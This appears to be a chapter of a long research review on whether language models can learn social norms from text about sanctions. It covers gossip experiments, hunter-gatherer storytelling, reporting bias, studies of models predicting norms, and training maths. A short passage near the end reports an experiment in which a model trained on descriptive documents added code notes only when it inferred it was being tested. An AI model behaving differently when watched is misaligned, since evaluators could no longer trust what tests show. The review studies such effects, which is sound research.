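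Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, added a sanction to a similar game. In their experiment, 216 people played in groups of four and changed groups after every round. Each player received ten points, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and split it equally among the members. Everyone played six rounds of each of three versions. The basic version had no messages. In the gossip version, players could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next group. The exclusion version also let the next group vote, after reading the notes, to exclude someone for a round, who then earned nothing.

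Players used more than 80% of their opportunities to send a note, and they wrote mostly about people who had contributed little. Over six rounds, they contributed an average of 17.5 points out of 60 in the basic version, 29.8 in the gossip version and 42.9 in the exclusion version, even though excluded players counted as contributing nothing. Contributions fell from round to round in the first two versions but rose in the third. Exclusion reduced earnings at first because it left fewer people to contribute, and the exclusion version produced the highest earnings of the three only by the sixth round.

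Some of the increase came before anyone had sent a note or lost a turn. In the first round, players contributed an average of 4.9 points in the basic version, 6.0 in the gossip version and 6.8 in the exclusion version. They already knew from the rules what others could do to them. Later, players who had been excluded contributed 2.9 points more than before, while the others contributed only 0.3 more over the same rounds. That comparison exaggerates the effect of exclusion, since the excluded players had usually contributed little and had more room to improve.

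The experiment shows that people behave better when gossip can lead to a sanction. It doesn't show how much they learn from hearing about someone else's sanction, because the notes described what players had contributed but not how later groups had treated them. In a direct test, some players would receive a note saying that another group had excluded a selfish member, and others would receive a note that mentioned only the selfishness.

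### Gossip in daily life

For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days to ask whether they had recently told or heard something about an absent person. The researchers avoided the word "gossip" because of its bad reputation. Of the 5,284 reports they collected, 36% were negative, 33% were positive and the rest were neutral.

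In 15% of the reports, participants said the person being discussed had broken a social norm or rule. That is about 780 conversations, or between two and three per participant over ten days. The real number was probably higher, because each survey covered only the most recent conversation. Gossip about broken norms described people as much less trustworthy and less warm than other gossip did.

When participants heard that someone they knew was untrustworthy, they tended to value the relationship less, and were less willing to help that person and more inclined to avoid them. Listeners can therefore help punish an offender without speaking to them. However, the researchers measured participants' intentions rather than their actions, and did not record whether the stories mentioned any punishment. People may also be more willing to believe and repeat bad news about those they already dislike,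 so the diary study can't show that the gossip caused the change.

### Punishment by talk among the Ju/'hoansi

The Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia traditionally hunted and gathered in small camps without formal leaders. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) analysed 308 conversations from Wiessner's field notes, about half from 1974 and half from 1996–97. Somebody criticised someone else's behaviour in 56% of them, while only 7% contained praise. The 56% figure isn't comparable with the 5% figure for policing, because Wiessner counted every conversation that contained even brief criticism and studied only groups of more than three people.

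Praise is scarce partly because the Ju/'hoansi value equality, and thanking someone for sharing food would imply that they had done more than their duty. Wiessner recorded only one case of praise for generosity. Someone who learned the camp's norms only from praise would be unlikely to learn that people had to share.

The Ju/'hoansi used jokes and mockery mainly against people who acted like "big shots", and criticised them more harshly if they took no notice. Wiessner describes two such men who didn't change their behaviour after being mocked and faced more severe criticism over the following days. People refused to share meat with one of them, and he left for several weeks. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat widely.

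The offender was often present or close enough to hear, so much of this criticism was not gossip in the strict sense, but everyone else could still learn from it. When a group criticised someone, an average of seven adults took part, and children were always there. A child could hear the complaint, see who agreed with it, and find out a few days later who had received no meat.

According to the website Peaceful Societies, 3% of the punishments by groups in Wiessner's study ended in violent brawls, and Wiessner concluded that alcohol and rapid social change had made verbal punishment less effective. She also warns that the conversations were not independent, since one offence could lead to several. Her study had no comparable camps where people didn't criticise each other, so we can't tell from her notes how much the criticism reduced offending. Frequent complaints about stinginess might mean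 that people enforced sharing successfully, or that many of them were stingy.

### Stories at night

In *Embers of Society* (2014), Wiessner compared what the Ju/'hoansi talked about by day and around the fire at night. Complaints, criticism and gossip fell from 34% of daytime conversations to 7% of those at night, while stories rose from 6% to 81%. The stories were often about people the listeners knew or had heard of, including people in distant camps, and covered such things as marriages, journeys and quarrels. Listeners could thus learn, without being accused of anything themselves, how people behaved in places where they might one day need help.

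*Cooperation and the Evolution of Hunter-Gatherer Storytelling*, by Daniel Smith and colleagues (2017), is a study of storytelling among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. In one Agta story, the sun and the moon fight over which should light the sky. The moon proves as strong as the sun, and they agree to share the work, one by day and the other by night. The researchers think such stories teach cooperation and equality between the sexes. About 70% of the 89 stories they examined from seven foraging societies dealt with social behaviour.

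The researchers then asked people in 18 Agta camps to name the best storytellers, and had them play a game in which they could keep rice or give it to others in the camp. Camps with more skilled storytellers were more generous. The researchers suggest that a shared story teaches each listener a norm and also lets everyone in the audience know that the others have heard it, so they can expect each other to follow the norm and can't easily plead ignorance.

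The stories may have made people generous, but the correlation has other possible explanations. People in a friendly camp may have more time and desire to tell stories. Good storytellers were also popular as campmates, which might have allowed them to choose generous camps. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to introduce storytellers or particular stories into some camps and not others. Even if the stories did cause the generosity, sanctions may have had little to do with it, since the sun and the moon in the story reach an agreement without either being punished.

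### False and selective gossip

People tend to believe gossip. In the Dutch diary study, participants rated the gossip they heard 6.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). They were only slightly more sceptical when the speaker had a conflict of interest with the person being discussed, and hearing the same story from more people made no difference. Conversation also discourages dissent. Baumeister and colleagues cite research on teenagers in which nobody challenged the gossip later if the first person to respond didn't.

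A false story can still teach a real norm. If a rumour wrongly claims that a nurse lost her job for stealing medicine, it harms her, but her colleagues are right to conclude that the hospital would dismiss a thief. The greater danger to learners is a speaker who presents a private grievance as a rule. Someone who envies a colleague's promotion may say that "people here" dislike ambition, and a newcomer can't easily check. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (2020), Wiessner writes that gossip sessions among the Ju/'hoansi changed behaviour only to a limited extent, perhaps because competition and jealousy motivated about 30% of the gossip.

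The same paper describes a way to reduce the problem. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts meet in the open air before audiences of between 30 and more than 200 people. Both sides tell their stories and others give their opinions, usually for one to three hours. The court then tries to agree on compensation for the victim so that the offender can rejoin the community. The audience still learns about the norm and the consequences of breaking it, but the accused is present and can respond.

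Even truthful gossip can mislead people about the risk of punishment, because nobody can gossip about an offence that nobody has discovered. Suppose 100 employees cheat on their expenses and the firm catches and dismisses five of them. An honest colleague may hear five stories about cheats, all ending in dismissal, although the real risk is 5%. One student in the survey by Baumeister and colleagues had learned that "People usually find out what you try to hide", which will seem true to anyone who judges by the secrets they have heard.

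This bias may keep the honest colleague from cheating. But some of the other 95 cheats will tell their friends that they got away with it. If she becomes one of those friends, what she hears will raise the value she attaches to cheating, just as stories of dismissals lowered it. Stories that exaggerate how often offenders are caught have the same weakness, because a listener who learns the true odds may stop believing the warning and perhaps the person who gave it.

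### Who the warning is for

Gossip about a sanction also works as a warning if the listener belongs to the group that would apply it. The fourth housemate hears about the lost dinners from the people who cook hers. The Ju/'hoansi child hears complaints from adults she depends on for food. Both can infer that the group would treat them the same way. In the game with exclusion, players became more generous as soon as they knew future partners could read about them and vote them out. By contrast, seeing a fine seems to have made some observers in the token game less generous, because they knew nobody could fine them.

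People seem to look for stories that could apply to them. Baumeister and colleagues cite research in which people aged 17 to 62 were most interested in gossip about others of their own age and sex, even strangers. But a listener can resemble the offender without being answerable to the same people. A teenager in London may be interested in how a Texas school punished someone her age for skipping classes, even though that school can't punish her.

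Members of a group don't all face the same risk of sanctions. In the games where everyone could see everything, Jolly and Chang found that how much players liked the person they exchanged messages with depended less on that person's contributions than it did when messages were impossible. Someone who gossips with the people who enforce a norm may therefore be treated more leniently than the person they gossip about.

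An outsider can learn the same facts without being threatened. Someone who reads Wiessner's article learns that a Ju/'hoansi man who boasts may lose his share of the meat, but the reader can boast at home without facing that penalty. A language model trained on the article is in much the same position, because the people in the camp will never decide whether to share food with it. It may learn what they disapprove of and how they respond, but it would need some other reason to follow the norm.

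## What does written text record about sanctions?

A language model can only learn about the rewards and punishments that somebody has written down. Wiessner recorded who lost their share of the meat, but nobody records most frowns, thank-yous and withheld invitations. Which ones get written down depends on the kind of text and who writes it.

### Who reports the consequence

Court reports describe punishments imposed by officials. They include the charge, the verdict and the sentence, often with the judge's remarks on why the act was so bad. They omit offences that nobody discovered or that the police settled with a warning, and they seldom record whether the offender's friends dropped him afterwards. Other news stories have the same gaps, and editors omit more by preferring unusual cases.

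An advice columnist tells a letter writer what other people will think of something he has done or wants to do. The columnist's own disapproval is a real sanction, but what the columnist says about other people's reactions is usually a prediction, such as "your sister won't forgive you", and readers rarely find out whether it came true.

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel, and strangers reply and vote on who was in the wrong. The text contains the sanction itself, the reasons for it, and a rough idea of how many people agree. But the voters hear only one side of the story, from someone with an interest in looking good, and the text often omits what the other person in the quarrel did next.

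A biography can follow its subject for decades and show rewards that come late, but it leaves out everyone who did the same things and never became notable enough for a biography. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, repeat a story that Cyc, a hand-built database of general knowledge, once yielded the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it included only famous people from that period. Someone who learned about careers from biographies might similarly conclude that leaving university to start a company makes people rich.

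Authors of fiction invent both the act and its consequence, so they can punish every villain if they like. Do they?

### How often wrongdoers are punished in stories

The best count comes from folktales. In *Folklore* (2019), the economists Michalopoulos and Xue used a catalogue that the folklorist Yuri Berezkin compiled from more than 6,000 books and articles. It lists 2,564 motifs, or recurring episodes and images, from the stories of 958 societies. The economists picked out 281 motifs containing words such as "cheat" and "trick", and had about 15 online workers read each one and say whether the character behaved antisocially and got away with it.

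The trickster succeeded in 46% of the 224 motifs that described antisocial behaviour, and failed or was punished in 36%. In most of the others, the workers couldn't tell the outcome. So the world's folktales don't follow Rymer's rule of poetical justice, at least where tricksters are concerned. The 36% overstates how often the tales show a sanction, because it includes tricks that simply go wrong. The catalogue also records only whether a society has a motif, so a tale that every child knows counts the same as one that only a single person told.

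Countries whose folktales punish tricksters more often are more trusting today. An increase of one standard deviation in the folklore measure goes with an increase of about 0.35 in trust. Among 6,554 children of immigrants in Europe, those whose parents came from countries with more of this folklore are also more trusting. Michalopoulos and Xue think stories may help pass trust down the generations. But parents pass on much besides stories, and people who already trust each other may prefer tales in which cheats lose.

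There seems to be no comparable count for novels or films, though software can detect some relevant features. *Analyzing Features for the Detection of Happy Endings in German Novels* (2016) reports that an earlier program recognised happy endings with an F1-score of 73%, which combines how many of them it found with how often it was right. But we can't infer from a happy ending what happened to the villain. *Moments for Perceptive Narration Analysis Through the Emotional Attachment of Audience* (2023) proposes labelling moments of "comeuppance" in films. Counting these would be an awkward way to count sanctions, because only one of the paper's two examples is a sanction. In that example, from *Up*, a court sends Carl to a retirement home after he hits a builder with his cane. In the other, from *Toy Story*, Woody kicks a game piece in a jealous temper and it bounces back into his face, which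 is deserved but accidental.

### What people don't bother to write

*Reporting bias* is Gordon and Van Durme's term for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They measured it in about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" appeared nearly five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common as phrases for motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

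The two main reasons they give are that writers leave out what readers already know and write about what interests people. Both make text less likely to record ordinary compliance. Millions of people pay for their shopping every day and nobody praises them for it, so there is nothing to report. But the bias doesn't always favour bad news. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", even though most races have more losers than winners.

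Reporting bias can also lead writers to mention an act but leave out its sanction. Gordon and Van Durme point out that nobody who writes that a suicide bomber blew himself up adds that he died. Similarly, a writer who mentions a murder conviction may not say that the murderer went to prison, but will say so if he walked free. This would make punishment look rarer than it is. However, people also report unsurprising facts that matter to them, and a long prison sentence matters. Which tendency is stronger probably varies by genre, so the proportion of crimes that are punished in text is a poor guide to the proportion in life.

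Readers can infer some of what a text leaves out. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "she lied to the tax office and got away with it" implies that people disapprove of such lies and usually expect them to have consequences. Researchers counting outcomes, as they did for television, would record this lie as unpunished, even though the sentence conveys the norm quite well.

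In the early 2020s, several teams had people write down unstated norms. For Social Chemistry 101, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues paid workers to write almost 300,000 rules of thumb about everyday situations taken from forums, short stories and an advice column. One rule was that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues built Scruples from 32,000 forum anecdotes and readers' verdicts on them. Moral Stories, by Denis Emelin and colleagues, comes closest to pairing acts with sanctions. Each of its 12,000 stories gives a norm, a situation, an action that follows the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each action. It therefore includes the ordinary good behaviour that reporting bias removes. But workers invented the consequences for the task, and a consequence could be a spilled drink rather than a sanction such as a scolding.

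### What models know about everyday norms

Later language models could still predict many such norms accurately. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. The American participants, who also numbered 555, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating.

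Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. Every participant had a larger average error. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the model's estimates too, it was still more accurate than 553 of them. Three other models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat between 96% and 99% of participants after rounding.

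This comparison favored the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with praying aloud on a bus may know that others do. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the norms too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People's mistakes differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates made the result much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates hardly helped, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

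Some of these mistakes seem to come from the text the models learned from. All four models in the 2025 study rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because writers often set romantic scenes there and seldom mention that the couple annoys other viewers. All four also rated mumbling there too harshly. The word "mumble" is usually a criticism, even though mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the models underrated reading in church, which the participants probably took to mean reading hymns and scripture.

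Models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. None reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. The survey relied heavily on students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students made little difference. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, found a similar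 weakness in estimates of moral values in 48 nations, including inaccurate stereotypes of non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. In general, they were more accurate about behaviour that people objected to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly in writing, though they tested only 15 behaviours. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since a guidebook may warn tourists not to kiss in the street but won't mention that they can read a newspaper there.

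All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models may have learned this from text, if people mostly mention a habit when somebody objects to it. But developers also train assistants to be cautious, which could have the same effect.

These studies show that models know what people consider appropriate, but none shows how much of this they learned from reading about sanctions. The studies tested finished assistants, so some of the models' knowledge may come from graders in post-training. Text also states many norms outright, such as "Please be quiet" on a library sign.

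### Knowing the pattern and following the norm

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that a model that learned the whole pattern of approval and disapproval from text would thereby have learned the norms. The paper is an earlier and longer statement of the theory that people act by predicting what someone like them would do.

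Under this theory, behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared even among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative, so someone who knows the pattern knows all there is to know about the norm. People also have to learn what counts as disapproval, so a reader who learns it from text isn't missing an inborn signal. Leibo and colleagues say explicitly that hearing about sanctions on other people is enough for someone to maintain a norm.

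The theory also holds that knowledge can lead to action without a separate desire. In one of its examples, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. In time she may not need to recall the rule. According to the theory, people can absorb norms the way they learn that Paris is the capital of France, which they hear so often that they know it without remembering any occasion when they heard it. A language model's weights would be the counterpart of this kind of memory.

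The reply is that predicting approval is different from being motivated by it. An undercover journalist in a criminal gang may know which acts would win the gang's respect without wanting to do any of them. The theory's definition of sensitivity to sanctions supports this reply, because it concerns how likely someone is to do the act themselves. The survey experiments measured how well models estimate other people's ratings, so by the theory's standard they don't show that a model has learned to follow any norm.

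A defender can answer that the journalist is also acting on a prediction. She asks what a journalist would do, and the gang's approval barely affects her answer. Leibo and colleagues accept that a story about a sanction will probably change listeners' behaviour if they regard themselves as members of the same group. So the disagreement is about whether a model has a group, or a settled idea of what kind of person it is. People get that idea partly from their own past. In the theory, someone who remembers happily listening to Mongolian folk music many times concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it. A model in pretraining has no such memories, because the text describes what others did.

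Leibo and colleagues are optimistic about giving a model an identity by instruction. In 2016, AI researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Leibo and colleagues argue that a robot run by a language model can be told to behave as a human janitor would, because the model has already learned which objects people want back. They add that when such systems fail, the failure resembles forgetting which role they were meant to play. If so, a model may follow a janitor's norms only while it keeps playing that role.

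## What does a model learn from predicting a punishment?

Suppose a man in a story finds a purse, keeps it and goes to jail. Someone who reads the story may become less inclined to keep a purse they find. A language model trained on the story gets better at predicting both that the man keeps the purse and that he goes to jail, but the training procedure does not directly use the punishment to discourage keeping the purse. What the model learns about the punishment can still affect its behavior indirectly.

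### A separate term for every token

Researchers call the pieces of text that a model predicts tokens. Pretraining works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which has one term for each token:

loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

Each p is the probability that the model gave the actual next token, based on the tokens before it. The term is zero if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) call this the dominant approach to pretraining.

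In the story about the purse, the word "kept" has its own term, which depends only on the words before it. The word "jail" has another term later. If the author had ended the story with "and nobody ever found out", the term for "kept" would be the same.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the act itself and a grader scores it. The two kinds of training change the weights in these directions:

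prediction: ∇ log p(act)

reinforcement learning: reward × ∇ log p(act)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change in the weights that raises log p(act) fastest. A positive reward makes the act more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares these two formulas for finetuning on example answers. This kind of finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining, according to *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) writes the prediction formula as a reinforcement-learning update in which the reward is always 1.

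Wu and colleagues also show that prediction can count as a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the text and 0 for anything else. The reward is the same whatever happens to the character, but it is weighted to give more influence to text the model gave a low probability. A story about a bishop who robs a bank will probably change a model's predictions about bishops more than a story about one who says Mass, even if the robber ends up in prison.

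### A hundred purses

Suppose a corpus contains 100 stories that all start the same way, with someone finding a purse. The character steals it in 30 of them and returns it in the other 70. Courts punish 27 of the 30 thieves and nobody who returns the purse. Call this the strict corpus.

If p is the probability that the model gives to theft, the terms for the character's decision add up to

−30 log p − 70 log (1 − p)

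The expected prediction loss is smallest when p, the predicted probability of theft, is 0.3. With enough data and a flexible enough network, an ideal predictor therefore learns that the character steals the purse 30% of the time. It also learns that 90% of thieves are punished.

The lenient corpus has the same stories, except that courts punish only three of the thieves. A model trained on it predicts punishment after 10% of thefts, but still predicts theft 30% of the time, because the number of punished thieves doesn't appear in the formula. Given the opening "She found a purse and", either model will write a theft in three stories out of ten. The model trained on the strict corpus will usually then write that she goes to jail. It has learned that theft leads to punishment, but is no less likely to write the theft, rather like the children who copy the bad behaviour from a story with a moral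 ending.

Reinforcement learning would treat the same facts differently. Suppose the model chooses what to do with the purse and receives −1 if a court punishes it and 0 otherwise. The average reward for theft is then −0.9 under the strict courts and −0.1 under the lenient ones, while the reward for returning the purse is always 0. Training pushes the probability of theft towards zero in both cases, at first nine times as fast under the strict courts.

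Sanctions can also affect the 30% before anyone writes the text. If real courts punish more purse thieves, fewer people may steal purses, and truthful reports will then contain fewer thefts for a model to imitate. The model would learn from the behavior of people who were deterred, without being deterred itself. But reporting bias weakens the link between what people do and what a model reads, and in fiction the author decides how many characters steal.

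### Putting the outcome first

A model can use the endings if it knows how a story ends before it predicts the act. In the strict corpus, 73 characters go unpunished, of whom 70 return the purse and three are thieves, so the probability of theft among unpunished characters is 3/73, or about 4%. In the lenient corpus, 27 of the 97 unpunished characters are thieves, or about 28%.

| What the model predicts | Strict corpus | Lenient corpus |
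|---|---|---|
| Theft, when the ending is unknown | 30% | 30% |
| Punishment after a theft | 90% | 10% |
| Theft by a character who will go unpunished | 4% | 28% |

To get the 4%, someone might condition on the outcome by beginning the prompt with "This is the story of a woman who was never in trouble with the law." The model must then connect an outcome at the start of a text with an act that comes later, but most stories tell events in the opposite order. News reports often give the court's sentence in the headline, but they then describe what a convicted person did. A model can learn from them how criminals behave, which doesn't help it much in predicting how people stay out of trouble.

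In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model of the same type as GPT on records of video games and simulated robots. They solved the problem of order by inserting, before each act, the total reward that the player or robot went on to receive, so that the model learned to predict acts from rewards. To use the model, they gave it a high total, let it predict an act, subtracted any reward the act earned, and repeated the process. In one illustration, a model trained only on random walks between connected points found the shortest routes when they asked for the highest reward.

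The researchers also trained the same network without the totals on four Atari games, so that it only imitated the recorded players. On a scale where 100 is a professional gamer's score, adding the totals raised the network's Breakout score from 139 to 268. The totals didn't help in Qbert. Across nine sets of robot data, the Decision Transformer averaged 75 and plain imitation averaged 46. The records contained good and bad play, and training with the outcomes allowed the model to imitate the good play.

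*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tested a simpler method on some of these tasks, which was to discard the unsuccessful records and train a small network to imitate the rest. The network beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets in which the reward came only at the end, and it trained in about a third of the time. With the strict corpus, a developer could likewise use the punishments to decide what the model reads, by deleting the 27 stories about punished thieves. A model trained on the other 73 would steal 4% of the time without any special prompt and without having read about a punishment.

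### Weak sanctions and lucky thieves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved how much an agent can gain by imitating only its successful attempts. For a single decision, the result is

relative gain in success rate = (spread of success rates ÷ average success rate)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the acts' success rates, weighted by how often the agent chooses each act. If success means going unpunished, conditioning raises the success rate from 73% to 96% in the strict corpus. In the lenient corpus it rises only from 97.0% to 97.2%, because thieves go unpunished almost as often as everyone else. Russo gives a more extreme example, in which one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. If the agent starts by choosing at random, conditioning raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

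Conditioning a model on a good outcome teaches it a norm only if violations in the text are punished fairly reliably. In the catalogue of the world's folktales, tricksters succeeded more often than they failed, so a model that imitated the characters who prosper would still cheat often.

The three unpunished thieves are a problem even in the strict corpus. They chose badly and were lucky, but a model that imitates everyone who went unpunished will imitate them too, and courts will punish 90% of its thefts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the same weakness with a gambling task. A safe choice always pays 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 about half the time, but its average result is a loss of 2.5. A third of the records that ended with a payment of 1 come from this gamble. A model that imitates those records therefore gambles a third of the time and averages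 −0.17, and more data will not correct this.

This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact conditioning on success can't lower the success rate. The model receives a payment of 1 more often than before, about 83% of the time instead of 50%, but it does badly on average because conditioning on success ignores how much is lost when the gamble fails. A model conditioned on going unpunished would likewise not distinguish a parking fine from a life sentence, since both count as punishment.

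Paster and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping records in which the agent behaved similarly and giving each record the average result of its group. Every story of theft in the strict corpus would then be labeled with a 10% chance of escaping punishment, however it ended, and a model asked for the best chance would always return the purse. Their method got the maximum score on the gambling task, while the Decision Transformer averaged about zero. Human readers may do something similar when they attribute a thief's escape to luck.

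### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues applied outcome conditioning to pretraining. They trained small models, with 124 million weights, on about 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, an automatic classifier rated how offensive each sentence was, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence based on its rating. They then prompted the model with the good marker to generate text. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally. The model could learn about things like grammar or history from offensive sentences without going on to write such sentences itself.

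They also tried multiplying the terms for each sentence by a factor that grows with its reward, so that an outcome does affect the term for the act. If the stories of punished thieves counted for a tenth as much as the others, a model trained on the strict corpus would learn to steal about 8% of the time instead of 30%. In practice, this method made the models only slightly less offensive and noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

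The markers recorded a classifier's rating of each sentence, not what happened to the characters. A politely worded account of a theft would probably get a good marker, and the victim's furious reply a bad one. To use the sanctions in a story, a developer would have to find out how it ends and then mark the earlier act accordingly.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a similar method on models with 1.7 billion weights. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages, and as the models wrote, a program discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. They then trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, because such training can undo earlier safety measures. Afterwards, models trained with the tag from pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only in later finetuning.

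Their other results suggest that deleting the bad examples can make a model less safe. When they kept only the safest text, compliance with harmful requests rose from 38.8% to 43.8%, perhaps because the training text no longer contained anything like those requests. Compliance fell to 33.6% when they put back unsafe passages rewritten with explanations and warnings, to 25.1% when they also added examples of refusals, and to 20.0% when they also added articles about why various harmful acts are wrong. An assistant has to recognise harmful requests, whereas a robot only needs to know which movements to copy. Because the materials were added cumulatively, it is hard to say how much the moral articles would have achieved alone. Those articles also explained ethics rather than telling stories about sanctions.

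More recent work has moved closer to reinforcement learning. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), another model judges the quality and safety of possible continuations during pretraining. The model being trained therefore gets feedback on its own writing, which it could not get from reading about other people's punishments.

### One network for every prediction

The calculation with the purses treats each prediction as unrelated to the others. In a real network, the same weights produce all of them, so learning to predict "jail" changes weights that also help predict "kept".

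When a model predicts "jail", it uses numbers that it computed earlier, while processing "kept". Training can therefore change how the model processes the theft so that it becomes better at predicting the punishment. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this happens by training some models so that errors on later tokens could not adjust earlier computations. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that ordinary training makes models prepare information in advance. With natural language, most of what helped with later tokens was already useful for predicting the next one, although larger models prepared more in advance.

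So reading about punishments could change how a model represents an act. It might represent keeping a purse, forging a cheque and opening a neighbour's letters as similar, because arrests and angry neighbours tend to follow all three. If it has also read about honest people who refuse to forge cheques, it may then predict that an honest person won't open the letters, even if no story says so. The model would then have learned something about norms that the calculation with the purses doesn't account for.

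Learning to predict punishments doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Training on the word "jail" in a story about a thief makes the punishment easier to predict, and as a side effect it can raise or lower the probability the model gives to theft. Grouping punished acts together would also help the model predict what a crook does next. A developer who wants the model to be honest still has to get it to predict an honest character.

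### Acting on a description

Text can also change how a model acts by describing somebody's behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 and other base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German, but the training text included no examples of it doing so. The researchers then asked questions in English, using a prompt that named Pangolin but didn't mention German, and checked whether the models answered in German. They call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant fact is in the training text, not the prompt.

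The training failed when the researchers described each chatbot in one sentence and repeated it hundreds of times. The largest GPT-3 model gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 differently worded descriptions of each chatbot, the figure rose to 17%. Even the smallest models could learn to say what a chatbot does, but acting on the description was harder, and larger models did it better. When the prompt named only the company that had made the chatbot, the model had to combine two facts, and the best result was 9%.

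A likely explanation is that ordinary text often describes people and then quotes them. A model that has read that a character comes from Berlin can predict her next line better if it uses that fact. Once it has learned to do this in general, a description of Pangolin affects its predictions of what Pangolin will say. When the model writes Pangolin's replies, those predictions are its behaviour, so no reward is needed. Berglund and colleagues leave open why varied wording helps. Perhaps a model that sees one sentence repeatedly learns only to repeat it, whereas a model that sees 300 versions learns the fact because they have little else in common.

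The original success rates were low, but later studies have found the same kind of learning in other models. Marks and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained Llama Nemotron on documents that said it added certain notes to its code only when someone was testing it. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Treutlein and colleagues in which models worked out a concept from many scattered clues, none of them enough on its own. A model might likewise work out a rule about purses from hundreds of plots that never mention the rule.

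Descriptions can also prepare a model for later training. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found that GPT-4o adopted a chatbot's behaviour more readily in training if it had first read descriptions of that chatbot. Berglund and colleagues gave a small model up to one point for a cheerful film review and ten extra points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A model that had read the same material without the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to do so. Like the children in Bandura's 1965 study, the first model used what it had learned when it was rewarded for doing so.

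Unlike a description of what Pangolin does, a story about a jailed thief describes what happened to somebody else. For the story to make a model more honest, the model would have to get from "thieves go to jail" to "the character I am writing doesn't steal". Experiments with descriptions of what graders reward come closer to testing this step. The model would also have to recognise that the lesson applies to it. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with an actor who has lost his memory and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realises that he might be Brad Pitt.

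## Which characters does a model learn from?

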